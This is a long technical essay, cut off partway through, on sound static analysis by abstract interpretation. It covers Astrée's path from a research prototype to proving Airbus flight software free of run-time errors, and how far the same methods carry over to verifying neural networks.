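# What the scaling history of program static analysis predicts for verifying large neural models

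## How a sound analysis works, for a program and for a neural network

Static program analysis automatically examines a program, without running it, to establish what the program can and cannot do. Compilers use it to decide which optimisations are safe, and makers of aircraft, cars and spacecraft use it to help check critical software. One analyser, Astrée, began as a research project in Paris in November 2001. Two years later, according to the École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, it automatically proved that the Airbus A340's primary flight-control software, 132,000 lines of C, contains no run-time errors. A run-time error is an operation with no defined result, such as division by zero, arithmetic overflow or access beyond the end of an array.

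Neural networks are also programs, though unusual ones, because training rather than a programmer sets the numbers that determine what they do. Abstract interpretation, the theory behind Astrée, applies to them too. Urban (2024), in *Static Analysis for Machine Learning*, credits Gehr and colleagues with first using it on networks, in 2018. Much of the work since then concerns small disturbances of a single input. People who worry about advanced AI would like proofs of alignment properties, which are much broader statements about what a model will or will not do in any situation it could meet, such as never deceiving its user. Whether the history of program analysis gives any reason to expect such proofs depends on how similar the two technologies are, which is hard to judge without seeing how a proof of this sort works.

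### Why every analyser gives something up

In the 1930s Turing proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program eventually halts. Rice extended the result in 1953 to all non-trivial properties of what programs do, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. This includes run-time errors such as division by zero. If we add a last line that divides by zero to any program P that performs no division, the new program divides by zero exactly when P halts. A tool that could always tell whether a program divides by zero could therefore also tell whether P halts, which Turing showed to be impossible.

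A verification method has to give up something. *Tutorial on Static Inference of Numeric Invariants by Abstract Interpretation* (Miné, 2017) sorts methods by what they give up, using a classification from Patrick and Radhia Cousot, who introduced abstract interpretation in 1977. Deductive methods give up full automation, since a person guides the proof and software checks the steps. Model checking gives up generality, since it works only on finite models or other restricted classes that have a decision procedure. Static analysis is automatic and covers every possible execution of the original source code, but it fails to prove some true properties.

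The failures come from approximation. An analyser of this kind runs the program on descriptions of sets of values instead of on the values themselves. The abstract domain is the family of shapes these descriptions can take. One of the simplest domains records only signs, with rules such as "positive plus positive is positive". Intervals record a lower and an upper limit for each variable. Polyhedra record linear inequalities between variables, which fit more tightly but take more computation. In any domain, the description has to contain every value the program can produce, and it may also contain values the program cannot produce.

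Urban illustrates this with a shopping bill in *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*. Four items cost €2.25, €2.95, €3.65 and €5.35, for a total of €14.20. Rounding each price up to a whole euro makes the sum easy and gives €16. If the shopper has €20, the rounded sum proves that the money is enough. If the shopper has €15, the same sum produces a warning, although the real bill is affordable. Rounding up to half euros gives €15 and removes the warning, but makes the arithmetic slightly harder.

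### Intervals in a loop

Loops are where program analysis gets difficult, because a loop can run any number of times and the analyser has to finish. Miné uses this one:

```
A = 0; B = 0;
while (A < 100) {
    A = A + 1;
    B = B + 1;
}
```

An interval analysis keeps one interval per variable for the point just before the test `A < 100`. Each interval covers all the values seen there so far, and each pass through the loop may enlarge it.

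| Pass | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0, 0] | [0, 0] |
| 2 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| 3 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| ... | ... | ... |
| 101 | [0, 100] | [0, 100] |
| 102 | [0, 100] | [0, 101] |
| 103 | [0, 100] | [0, 102] |

The interval for A stops growing at pass 101, when it is [0, 100]. Only values in [0, 99] pass the loop test, the loop body turns these into [1, 100], and including the starting value 0 gives [0, 100] again. A description that another pass through the loop leaves unchanged is called a fixpoint, and it covers every number of iterations. Since the loop ends only when A is at least 100, the analyser can conclude that A equals 100 afterwards.

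B's range never stops growing, because no test mentions B. Widening solves this by replacing any bound that is still moving from one pass to the next with infinity. B becomes [0, +∞], adding one changes nothing, and the analysis stops. Widening also reduces the number of passes needed for A from a hundred to a few. A's upper bound jumps to infinity on the second pass, and one further pass without widening brings it back to 100, because the test removes everything above 99 before the addition.

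In every real execution B equals A, so it ends at 100, but the analyser computes its range as [0, +∞]. If B is a signed 32-bit integer, whose largest value is 2,147,483,647, the analyser must warn that `B = B + 1` may overflow. This is a false alarm, since the overflow cannot happen. More passes would not help, but a domain that can express the relation A = B, such as polyhedra, would.

False alarms also arise without loops. Another of Miné's programs takes an x between −10 and 10, excludes x = 0, and then divides x by its absolute value. The division is safe, but the analyser warns of a division by zero because any single interval that covers both the negative and positive values also includes zero. The École Normale Supérieure gives a similar C program, in which a true-or-false variable records whether X is zero and a later line computes 1/X only if X is nonzero. Astrée gives no warning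 for that program because one of its domains tracks the relation between the two variables.

### Sound, complete and specified

Write P for the set of states that the program can reach, A for the set that the analyser computes, and S for the set of states that the specification allows. The specification is the exact statement of what the tool has to prove. A successful proof has the form

$$P \subseteq A \subseteq S.$$

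The first inclusion is soundness. If it holds for every program, the verifier never reports a false property as proved. The analyser checks the second inclusion and raises an alarm when it fails. The alarm alone does not show whether P leaves S (a genuine error) or only A does (a false alarm).

An analyser that flagged every operation in every program would be sound but useless. It is hard to be sound and still raise few false alarms. The École Normale Supérieure puts typical false-alarm rates for general-purpose analysers at 10% to 20% of a C program's basic operations. Even a rate of 1% leaves 1,000 false alarms in a program with 100,000 operations, and someone has to examine each one before the program counts as proved.

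A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds. The argument about P and the division by zero shows that no sound verifier can be complete for run-time errors in all programs. However, the introductory page *Abstract Interpretation* points out that tools with very few or no false alarms are in industrial use for specific families of programs and properties. This is possible because undecidability applies to all programs taken together, and flight-control code is a narrow and fairly regular subset of them.

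The programming language also supplies the specification for run-time errors, which matters for the comparison with neural networks. If an array has ten cells, any index into it has to lie in [0, 9], and a tool can derive that condition mechanically from the program text, without an engineer specifying what the software is for.

### A network as a program without loops

A feedforward neural network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before, adds a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function. The commonest choice in this literature is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Urban writes small networks out as ordinary code, two lines to a neuron:

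```
x10 = -0.31 * x00 + 0.99 * x01 + (-0.63)
x10 = 0 if x10 < 0 else x10
```

*Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) describes such a network as a straight-line program that assigns each neuron at most once. It has no loops, so the analyser needs neither a fixpoint search nor widening, and every run ends after the same number of steps. In this respect a network is simpler than the little program with A and B.

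The difficulty comes from the ReLUs. Each one is a branch, active if it passes its input through and inactive if it returns zero. Once a verifier has fixed the direction of every branch, the network is a single linear function on the inputs that take those branches. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) notes that each case is then a linear program, which existing algorithms can solve quickly and reliably. A verifier could check every case in turn and be certain to finish. Verification is therefore decidable for ReLU networks and linear properties, and a verifier can be both sound and complete, which is impossible for programs in general.

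But a network with n ReLUs can have 2ⁿ cases, as Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reluplex*. The networks they studied, prototypes for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, had 300 ReLUs each, and 2³⁰⁰ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many of these cases never occur, and a good algorithm can skip most of the others, but the problem is NP-complete, so no one expects a method that is fast on every network.

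Decidability also depends on the type of network. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied whether a given transformer encoder, a relative of the networks behind today's language models, accepts any input at all. The question is undecidable for encoders in the idealised form that theorists usually study. It becomes decidable when the encoder computes with numbers of fixed width, as real hardware does, though in some of these cases it is provably harder in the worst case than for ReLU networks. A chatbot also runs its network once for each fragment of text and feeds the result back in, so treating the network as loop-free covers only one step of an answer.

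### Intervals in a network

Since going through all the cases is hopeless for a network of any size, verifiers approximate here too. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ each lie in [−1, 1]. One layer computes

$$y_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad y_2 = x_1 - x_2,$$

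and the next computes $z = y_1 + y_2$. Interval arithmetic puts $y_1$ in [−2, 2] and $y_2$ in [−2, 2], both of which are exactly right. Adding the two intervals then puts $z$ in [−4, 4]. But $z$ is just $2x_1$, so its true range is [−2, 2], half as wide.

The error arises at the last addition. For $z$ to reach 4, $y_1$ and $y_2$ would both have to be 2, but $y_1$ is 2 only when both inputs are 1, and in that case $y_2$ is 0. The intervals record the range of each variable but not how the variables depend on each other, just as the interval analysis of the loop could not express that B equals A.

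Three specifications for $z$ show what follows. The interval analysis proves "z is at most 5", correctly. It cannot prove "z is at most 3", which is true, so the result is a false alarm. It cannot prove "z is at most 1" either, and this time the alarm is genuine, because $x_1 = 1$ gives $z = 2$. The analysis is sound, since it never certifies a false bound, and incomplete, since its output is the same kind of alarm in the last two cases. A complete verifier would return a proof for one and a counterexample for the other. Current tools get closer to this by carrying each neuron's bounds as linear expressions in the inputs, so that $x_2$ cancels, or by cutting the problem into pieces. (Cutting the square of inputs into four quarters is already enough for intervals to prove "z is at most 3".)

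In a real network, this slack builds up from layer to layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured it incidentally, when a method for splitting the computation across two processors forced them to use plain intervals at some layers. The final bounds differed from those of the tighter calculation by about 2.5 in a network with four layers of 256 neurons, and by about 750 with six layers.

Urban's talk gives an example closer to engineering, a toy network that takes an aircraft's weight and speed, the wind, the slope of the runway and two other quantities, and chooses between landing and going around. It has twelve ReLUs, so there are at most 4,096 cases. The specification says that the first output exceeds the second whenever all six rescaled inputs lie in [−1, 1]. Interval analysis bounds the first output minus the second within [−6171.35, 5000], and it raises an alarm because this range includes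 negative values. Working backwards through Urban's figures shows that the lower limit requires one neuron in the third layer to equal 118.99 in one calculation and 0 in another, which is impossible for any input. The alarm is therefore no evidence that the network is unsafe, and the analysis has failed to determine whether the network meets the specification.

### What a network's specification looks like

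An analyzer can check a program for run-time errors without the developer writing a specification, but a neural network has no equivalent default check. A network will turn nearly any list of numbers into another without crashing, and whether the output is acceptable depends on what the network is meant to do. The developer has to express that as two formulas, a precondition that defines a set of inputs and a postcondition that the output must satisfy for every input in the set.

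By far the most studied specification is local robustness. Let $f$ be a classifier that gives each class $i$ a score $f_i(x)$ and answers with the class that scores highest. Take one input $x_0$, say a photograph, with the correct class $c$, and choose a small distance $\varepsilon$. The network is locally robust at $x_0$ if

$$\forall x:\quad \|x - x_0\|_p \le \varepsilon \;\Longrightarrow\; f_c(x) > f_j(x) \ \text{ for every } j \ne c.$$

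The subscript $p$ specifies the norm used to measure distance. With the most common choice, the maximum norm, every pixel may change by up to $\varepsilon$ independently of the others. This suits interval analysis, because each pixel can start as an interval of width $2\varepsilon$. The analyser pushes these intervals through the layers, and if the lower bound on $f_c - f_j$ is positive for every rival class $j$, the proof is complete. The proof covers infinitely many images, which testing cannot do, but it applies to an ideal network that computes with exact real numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that a deployed network, which uses rounded arithmetic, can behave differently.

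The formula is attractive because it needs no definition of a cat or a stop sign. It takes the label of one example and requires the classifier to give nearby inputs the same label. Without such a definition, though, the requirement is fairly weak. Singh and colleagues observe that a classifier that gives the same answer to every input is perfectly robust. A proof for one photograph also gives no information about the next one.

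A global property's precondition does not refer to any particular example. For the collision-avoidance networks, a global property is easy to write because the inputs are quantities like distance and speed. One such property is that if the other aircraft is far away, the advice has to be "clear of conflict". Never deceiving a user would be a global property over text, but Singh and colleagues consider global properties for images and text hard even to formulate, because a single pixel or input number has no clear meaning that a formula could refer to.

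## How Astrée went from research prototype to Airbus flight software

The Cousots published their theory in 1977, and work on Astrée began 24 years later. *ASTRÉE*, a set of lecture slides by Mauborgne, one of the tool's developers, traces the project to Airbus's plans in 2001 for a very large new aircraft. The aircraft would depend on much more software than earlier models, and testing all of it to the usual level of confidence would have cost too much.

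Airbus reviewed the available tools and found that none suited it well. It had no formal specifications to verify its software against. It could not hire many highly trained proof specialists, and its engineers could not examine long lists of false alarms. Bug finders, which search for likely errors but may miss some, would also have helped little, because critical software written under strict rules contains very few bugs. Run-time errors were a practical target because checking for them requires no separate specification.

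Airbus, several academic groups and the tool makers AbsInt and Polyspace were then partners in a European research project called Daedalus. Patrick Cousot argued there that an analyser specialised for one class of programs would be faster and more precise on that class. Astrée was the test of this claim. Mauborgne dates Astrée's informal start to December 2001, while the École Normale Supérieure gives November 2001.

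### From 1,200 alarms to none

The eight researchers began with 10,000 lines of avionics code, which they proved free of run-time errors in June 2002. They then moved to the A340's primary flight-control software, which runs on the computers between the pilot's controls and the aircraft's moving surfaces. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2003) explains why they developed the tool on a program that had already run for ten years without a run-time error. This let them presume that every alarm was false and treat it as a fault in the analyser.

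Astrée's developers ran the analysis, picked an alarm and worked backwards through the program to the place where the computed ranges had become too wide. Sometimes a more exact rule for one operation or a more gradual widening solved the problem. Other times no existing abstract domain could express the missing fact, so they had to design a new one. A single repair typically removed dozens or hundreds of alarms, because the same imprecision occurred in many places and each overly wide range caused further alarms downstream.

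The alternative was to accept the alarms and check them by hand. Blanchet and colleagues estimated that a 5% false-alarm rate on a program of a few hundred thousand lines would take several person-years to check. Cousot's *Vérification de l'absence d'erreurs à l'exécution dans des logiciels industriels critiques* (2007) reports that a commercial analyser took three and a half days on the A340 program and raised 4,200 alarms. Astrée's published results on the A340 and A380 follow.

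| Program | Lines of C | Time | Memory | Alarms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A340, mid-2003 | 132,000 | 1 h 40 min | 550 MB | 1,200 before refinement, 11 after | Blanchet and colleagues |
| A340, November 2003 | 132,000 | 1 h 20 min | 300 MB | 0 | École Normale Supérieure |
| A380, from 2004 | 700,000 | 6 h | not given | 0 | Mauborgne |
| A380, October 2007 | 1,000,000 | 34 h | 8 GB | 0 in November 2004 | Cousot |

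All the A340 runs used ordinary PCs. Blanchet and colleagues cut their running time to 40 minutes and memory use to 150 MB by reusing information from an earlier run.

The two A380 rows differ a lot, probably because the program kept growing. Cousot's slides date the zero-alarm result to November 2004, then list the software as "now" a million lines long, without giving an alarm count for that size. *Static Analysis and Verification of Aerospace Software by Abstract Interpretation*, by Bertrane, Cousot and colleagues, reports no false alarms and analysis times of 2 to 53 hours across the two families of flight-control programs, depending on size. The 34-hour figure is therefore plausible for a later version.

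Cousot's slides also list 20,000 lines for the flight-control software of an "A220", next to 130,000 and 250,000 for two versions of the A340 software. "A220" is almost certainly a misprint for A320. Airbus had no A220 in 2007 and first used that name in 2018, for a jet that Bombardier had designed. The A320 was the first Airbus airliner with digital fly-by-wire controls, so the list would naturally start with it. Since the correction is a guess, I would not put much weight on the 20,000 figure when estimating how fast flight software grew.

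Adapting Astrée to the A380 took much less time than the three years spent developing it for its first program family. Work on the A380 code began in January 2004, and Airbus was using Astrée on it operationally by the end of that year, shortly before the aircraft's first flight in April 2005. The A380 software was more complex and followed different coding practices, but Bertrane and colleagues say the developers could reuse many of the abstract domains.

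### How Airbus engineers removed the last alarms

In 2007 two Airbus engineers described the same process from the user's side in two reports on one 200,000-line control program. *Astrée* (Delmas and Souyris) is the fuller account, while *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* (Souyris and Delmas) puts more emphasis on safety. Each analysis took about six hours on a PC with 16 GB of memory.

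The engineers had to account for every alarm, because one alarm can hide another. After warning about an operation such as an invalid array access, Astrée continues only with the executions in which the error did not happen. Suppose X lies between 0 and 10 and the program computes 1/X on two successive lines. Astrée warns only about the first division, because X must be nonzero in any execution that reaches the second. An engineer who wrongly dismisses that warning will get no warning about the second division.

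Before the first run, the engineers rewrote or removed some assembly-language functions. They also gave Astrée the range of sine and cosine (−1 to 1), a range for every hardware input, and a limit of 3.6 million passes through the program's main loop, which is ten hours of operation at one pass every 10 milliseconds. The first run produced 467 alarms.

Many of these came from SYNC, a small block of code that the program uses in many places. In one place its input lay between about −5,000 and 6,700, and Astrée computed an output range roughly 200 times wider. A later use of SYNC started from this inflated range and ended with the largest range a floating-point number can have, so Astrée warned of an overflow. No setting available to the engineers could fix this, so they extracted a small example and sent it to the Astrée team. The team found that the tool was widening too often in this code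 and delivered a new version with an option to widen less often, which left 327 alarms.

The next group of alarms centred on a function that interpolates between values in a table. The function divides by the difference between two neighbouring entries. In the case that Delmas and Souyris examined, neighbours always differ by more than 1, so the division is safe. Astrée could not prove this because it analysed all positions in the table together and so lost the information about which entries were neighbours. The engineers inserted two directives that made Astrée analyse each position separately. This removed the alarms in the function and many others that depended on its results, leaving 11 alarms.

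At least two of the 11 alarms were genuine. In one, the program checks that two hardware inputs are each at least 25 and then divides by their sum. Hardware can change an input between the check and the division, so the sum could be zero. In the other, the program stores 3,090,427,953 in a signed 32-bit integer, whose maximum is 2,147,483,647. Most compilers handle this predictably, but the C standard leaves the outcome to the compiler, and Souyris and Delmas suggest a small source code change that avoids the problem.

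Delmas and Souyris conclude that a "non-expert user from industry" brought the alarm count to zero. That fairly describes who did the tuning, but the user could get help from Astrée's developers. The developers also helped with another program in the report, which reformats data and is at the edge of the family of programs Astrée was built for. One false alarm there concerned a table with meaningful entries only up to position 1,118, where Astrée calculated that the program might read as far as position 1,458. A directive tightened the computed bound to almost exactly the true one, but the alarm disappeared only after the developers improved how two of the abstract domains exchange information.

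Neither report counts the hours of work it took to reach zero false alarms. Users gave Astrée hints about where to be more precise. Astrée checks these hints, so a bad one can waste time but cannot produce a false proof. Users did not have to supply loop invariants, the facts that hold on every pass through a loop, which a person normally has to provide in a deductive proof.

The continuing dependence on the developers was a drawback. Delmas and Souyris warn that any change to a program may make the analyser too imprecise, in which case the supplier has to adapt it. They expected each customer to need a one-to-one relationship with the supplier and to disclose a good deal about its code. Kästner, Wilhelm and colleagues are more optimistic in *Astrée*, a 2010 paper from AbsInt and the École Normale Supérieure. They say users rarely have to change their settings as a program evolves. Both accounts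 can be right if most updates reuse familiar coding patterns and only new patterns, like SYNC, require the developers' help.

### A spacecraft study and a commercial licence

Between 2006 and 2008, Astrée's developers applied it to software that monitors the Automated Transfer Vehicle, the European Space Agency's uncrewed cargo ship, and can bring it to a safe state. Moving to a new field took extra work, even though the program had only 14,000 lines, about a tenth of the A340 program, and was also control software that ran in a fixed cycle. Bertrane and colleagues had to add new abstract domains because the spacecraft's software uses quaternions, groups of four numbers that describe an orientation in space. The analysis then took under an hour and raised no false alarms.

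Astrée's proof applies to a C version generated from a design model, but the software that flew was written in Ada. AbsInt's current product page, *Fast and sound static analysis*, therefore overstates the result when it says that the proof enabled the agency to carry payloads to the International Space Station.

Airbus also needed long-term support for Astrée, because it maintains aircraft for more than 20 years and regularly patches their software. Mauborgne gives this as the reason for the 2008 decision to sell the rights to AbsInt, a Saarbrücken company that already made other analysis tools. Kästner and colleagues say Astrée became commercially available in February 2009, while the École Normale Supérieure says December. By either date, Astrée had taken about eight years to become a product, five or six of them after the first zero-alarm result on a full flight-control program.

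### What certification gives credit for

Civil aircraft software must satisfy DO-178, a standard that sets objectives for how developers verify it. A proof earns certification credit if the authorities accept it in place of the review or testing otherwise needed to meet an objective. In *Towards an Industrial Use of Sound Static Analysis*, Miné and Delmas (2015) put verification at more than half the total cost of developing avionics software, so the potential savings are large.

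Revision B of the standard, in force when Astrée first analysed the A340 and A380, mentions formal methods but gives no guidance on using them. Revision C, which has applied to new developments since 2014, comes with a supplement, DO-333, that provides it. DO-333 names abstract interpretation as one of three accepted families of methods, alongside deductive proof and model checking. The main condition is that the method must be sound, which the applicant has to justify.

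Under DO-333, a sound analysis of source code can replace some human reviews. It can also replace some tests of the compiled program, including tests for arithmetic overflow and array-bounds violations, but only if the developer shows that compilation preserves the property being checked. To meet this condition, Airbus was experimenting with CompCert, a compiler with a proof that the machine code behaves as the source code specifies.

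By 2015 Airbus was claiming certification credit for several kinds of proof. Deductive proofs had replaced unit tests on some small C programs, and abstract interpretation supplied upper bounds on memory use and execution time for many products. Airbus did not yet claim credit for Astrée, which it ran before certification on programs of up to 650,000 lines at the standard's most demanding safety level. It planned to do so "in the near future", but the tool would first have to pass a qualification process. So for more than a decade after the A340 result, Astrée's proofs gave Airbus additional assurance but did not formally replace any of the reviews or tests that the standard required.

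### What the proofs cover

A zero-alarm result means that no execution allowed by the stated assumptions can contain a run-time error of the kinds Astrée checks, such as an overflow or a division by zero. A program with no such errors would pass even if it moved the aircraft's elevators the wrong way. Souyris and Delmas say that the absence of run-time errors does not prove a program safe. They call even Airbus's full set of analyses, which also covered execution time, memory use and floating-point accuracy, only a first step towards assessing safety.

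Proving more would require a model of the aircraft. Astrée analyses control software in open loop, which means that its only information about the outside world is the ranges of the inputs. It does not model how the aircraft responds to a command, or how that response changes the next sensor reading. Bertrane and colleagues explain that proving properties such as stability requires analysing the program together with a model of the machine it controls, and they leave this to future research. Astrée can also check assertions that a user writes into the code, but the user has to decide what to assert.

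Astrée's proofs also depend on the assumptions engineers supply. If an engineer declares that a sensor value stays between 0 and 10, the proof does not apply to a flight in which the sensor returns 11. Bertrane and colleagues therefore urge users to review such declarations with the greatest care. Engineers can often avoid the problem by declaring the full range that the hardware register can hold, although wider input ranges make false alarms more likely.

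### AstréeA and 1.6 million lines of concurrent code

The flight-control programs run their tasks in a fixed order. Much other aircraft software is concurrent, with several processes that share memory and can interrupt one another, so a sound analysis has to cover every order in which their steps could interleave. Airbus provided a concurrent program with 15 processes and 1.6 million lines, and the Astrée team extended the tool to handle it, eventually under the name AstréeA.

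The early prototype analysed each process separately and assumed that the others might write any of their possible values to shared memory. Bertrane and colleagues first tried it on a reduced version of the program with five processes and 100,000 lines, which took 1 hour 40 minutes and gave about 100 alarms. The full program was sixteen times as long, took 50 hours and gave about 12,000 alarms, roughly 120 times as many, though the developers had not yet tuned the abstractions as they had for flight control.

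*Static Analysis of Embedded Asynchronous Real-Time Software*, a grant summary from the French research funding agency ANR, says that it took four years to analyze the full program, "albeit with many alarms". A second phase began in December 2011, with €517,939 in funding over 48 months. It aimed to eliminate false alarms by repeating the method that had worked for Astrée.

Miné reports in *AstréeA*, written around 2015, that alarms on the target applications fell from a few tens of thousands to around a thousand. Some of the reduction came from taking into account that the operating system runs all processes on a single core and always gives priority to the most urgent one. The resulting rate of about one alarm per 1,600 lines is much better than the A340's starting point of one per 110. But a thousand unexplained alarms still leave the program unproved, and Miné described AstréeA as a work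 in progress whose results did not yet match Astrée's.

AbsInt has since added the analysis of concurrent code to the commercial product. *Software Integrity for Safety-Critical Applications* (Kästner, 2025) lists data races and deadlocks among the errors that Astrée detects. A data race occurs when processes access the same data without proper coordination, and a deadlock occurs when processes wait for each other forever.

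### Astrée today

AbsInt still develops Astrée and publishes two major releases a year. According to its product page, Airbus has used the tool since 2003 in developing safety-critical software for several aircraft series. Most of the other customers named there are outside aviation. Bosch bought a worldwide licence after its steering division replaced older tools with Astrée in 2018. Framatome uses it on a control platform for nuclear reactors, and MTU Friedrichshafen uses it on the software of emergency generators for power plants, as part of the certification process.

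Astrée now accepts C++ as well as C, with the same restrictions on programming style. AbsInt warns that heavy use of C++'s more dynamic features may make analysis times and results unsatisfactory. In 2020 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that only Astrée and one other tool met its criteria for sound analysis. The newer customers evidently find Astrée worth paying for, but AbsInt gives no program sizes or alarm counts for them, so it is unclear how often they reach zero alarms.

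## What made Astrée precise on large programs

Astrée's developers started from a sound, fast analyser they had already written for smaller programs. Its basic domains were intervals and a clock domain, which handles counters. A program that counts external events adds at most one to the count on each pass through its main loop, so the count cannot exceed the number of passes. A ten-hour limit on operation keeps that number to 3.6 million. With intervals alone, the analyser could not bound the counter and would warn of an overflow.

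This starting point could not express most of the facts that make a flight-control program safe. After the refinements, Blanchet and colleagues saved everything Astrée had established about the A340 program's main loop in a 4.5-megabyte text file. It held about 16,500 intervals, 25,400 clock facts, 38,300 relations between pairs of variables, 1,900 ellipses and 100 decision trees. These facts involved more than 16,000 floating-point constants, and Astrée had to compute most of them because at most 550 appear in the program.

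### From a false alarm to a remedy

The team wrote a slicer to help trace each false alarm to its cause. A slicer extracts only the statements that can influence a chosen operation. The slices were far too large to be useful, so people kept tracing alarms by reading the code.

*Why does ASTRÉE scale up?* (Cousot, Cousot and colleagues, 2009) describes remedies for imprecision that take very different amounts of effort. The easiest is to change a setting, or to insert a directive that makes Astrée more precise at one point in the program. Making the rule for one operation more exact, or passing a fact from one domain to another, means changing the analyser itself. Adding a new domain, which end users cannot do, is the last resort because its designer has to choose a representation, write sound rules for every kind of statement in the language, devise a widening, and connect the domain to the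 others.

The developers also preferred the weakest domain that would remove an alarm, because every domain takes time and memory on the whole program.

### Thresholds for intervals

When a bound keeps moving, Astrée widens it to the next value on a finite list of thresholds, and to infinity only when the list runs out.

Suppose X starts at 5 and each pass of a loop computes X = 0.9X + 35. X rises towards 350, and no test in the program limits it. With powers of ten as thresholds, the analyzer raises its upper bound on X to 100 and then to 1,000, where it stops because 0.9 × 1,000 + 35 is only 935. Further passes without widening can then lower the bound towards 350. Any threshold of 350 or more would have worked. More generally, for X = αX + β with α between 0 and 1 and β positive, the list must include a number at or above β/(1 − α), so nobody has to know the exact limit in advance. Blanchet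 and colleagues used thresholds that grow by a constant factor. The factor hardly mattered at first, but they needed a smaller one to remove some of the last alarms.

Deciding when to widen took more work. Cousot and colleagues give a loop that repeatedly sets X to Y + 2 and Y to 0.99X + 3. In real executions X never exceeds 500 and Y never exceeds 498. If the analyser widens both on every pass, Y's bound rises to a threshold, X's bound goes 2 above it and jumps to the next threshold, and this pushes Y's bound up again, and so on to infinity. The developers first tried skipping widening whenever some variable had just become stable. This worked on small programs, but in a large program some variable becomes stable on practically every pass, so Astrée almost never widened except when a backup rule forced it to. They then gave each interval, octagon or other fact its own counter, which determines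 when to widen that fact alone. In the example, this gives upper bounds of 1,002 for X and 1,000 for Y after seven passes, which are about twice the true limits but easily low enough to rule out an overflow.

### Octagons on small packs of variables

Intervals cannot relate one variable to another. The octagon domain can, using constraints of the form

$$\pm X \pm Y \le c.$$

With two variables, these constraints enclose a shape with at most eight sides, hence the name. Octagons can express A = B as the pair A − B ≤ 0 and B − A ≤ 0. This removes the false overflow alarm from the earlier loop where A and B both count to 100.

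Polyhedra can express more than octagons, but the time and memory they need can grow exponentially with the number of variables. For octagons, memory grows with the square of the number of variables and time with the cube, which is still too much for a whole flight-control program. The A340 program has about 10,000 global variables, so an operation that the analyser has to repeat constantly would take about a trillion steps. Mauborgne says that only a complexity slightly above linear is practical on industrial code.

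Most of the trillion steps would be wasted, since few pairs of variables are related. Astrée therefore sorts variables into small packs before the analysis and uses one octagon per pack. Each block of source code gets a pack of the variables that appear together in its linear assignments and tests. On the A340 program this produced 2,600 packs with an average of four variables. If every pack had exactly four, the cubes of the pack sizes would add up to about 166,000, roughly six million times less than for a single octagon. A longer program has more packs but not larger ones, so the total number of steps grows linearly with program length.

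Packing loses any relation between variables that never share a pack, but larger packs did not improve precision for this family of programs. Only 400 of the 2,600 octagons improved the result. Astrée reports which ones did, so the developers could run a full analysis overnight and use only the helpful packs the next day. This is safe even after the program changes, because a missing pack can cause false alarms but cannot make Astrée miss a real error.

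Octagons were also sufficient in some places where they looked too weak. Consider this fragment:

```
R = X - Z;
L = X;
if (R > V) L = Z + V;
```

Afterwards L is at most X. Proving this requires showing that Z + V < X, which relates three variables, so an octagon cannot express it. However, Astrée can use the range of V to bound L − Z, and these bounds are enough to show that later operations on L do not overflow. The exact relation was unnecessary because the goal was only to exclude run-time errors.

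Astrée also had to limit the size of its decision trees, which record facts such as "if B is true, X is not zero". A tree can double in size with each true-or-false variable. A looser rule for grouping variables into packs removed more false alarms, but it put up to 36 true-or-false variables in one pack, which made the analysis very slow. Blanchet and colleagues capped the number at three and found the analysis both fast and precise.

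### Keeping execution paths apart

An analyser normally merges its descriptions of two program branches when they rejoin. This causes the false alarm in Miné's program that divides a nonzero x by its absolute value. The division is safe on both the negative and positive paths, but the merged interval contains zero.

Trace partitioning delays the merge by analysing the code after the test once for each branch and combining the results later. It can also separate the passes of a loop, or the possible values of a variable. Separating loop passes is necessary for handling interpolation tables precisely, because the number of passes a search loop makes determines which cell of the table contains the input. Astrée can then apply the right formula to each range of inputs.

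When Astrée keeps paths separate, every extra test can double the number of cases, so thirty tests in a row can create about a billion. Cousot and colleagues show a small program on which Astrée runs out of memory if the user makes it keep all paths separate, although it finishes immediately with the default settings. Astrée therefore partitions only in selected places and merges the cases by the end of the function. In 2003 users selected the functions, but by 2009 a quick preliminary analysis could insert the partitioning directives automatically.

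### Algebra that allows for rounding

Interval arithmetic also loses precision within a single expression. If X lies in [0, 1], evaluating X − 0.2X piece by piece gives [−0.2, 1], because the calculation treats the two occurrences of X as independent. Simplifying the expression to 0.8X first gives the exact range [0, 0.8].

This simplification is not quite valid on a computer, because the processor rounds the result of each floating-point operation to limited precision. Kästner and colleagues give the example of (x + a) − (x − a), which should equal 2a. With a = 1 and x = 1,125,899,973,951,488, their program prints 134,217,728 instead of 2.

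Astrée handles floating-point rounding by linearisation, which rewrites an expression as a weighted sum of variables plus an interval large enough to cover every possible rounding error. In an example from Bertrane and colleagues, X + 2Y is computed in single precision with both variables between −100 and 100. Astrée can treat the result as the exact sum plus an error of at most about 0.00006 in either direction. The octagons and other domains can then use ordinary algebra. Linearisation is sound only if the expression cannot overflow, so Astrée first checks that with plain intervals.

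Small errors can still build up over a long flight. Generated code sometimes divides a variable by a constant at the start of a pass and multiplies it by the same constant at the end. In exact arithmetic the value would not change, but rounding can make it slightly larger each time. Another special domain bounds this growth as a function of the clock, which gives a fixed bound only if the number of passes is limited. With a relative error of 10⁻⁷ per pass, 3.6 million passes multiply the value by at most about 1.43, which is harmless.

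### The filter domain

Digital filters smooth the readings from sensors, and control software is full of them. Many compute each output from the current input and the two previous outputs. According to Feret, in *Static Analysis of Digital Filters*, the lack of a suitable domain for them caused almost all the alarms that remained in one family of critical software. A simple filter of this kind, which Feret (2005), in *Numerical Abstract Domains for Digital Filters*, uses as a case study, is

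$$y_n = 1.5\,y_{n-1} - 0.7\,y_{n-2} + x_n, \qquad -1 \le x_n \le 1.$$

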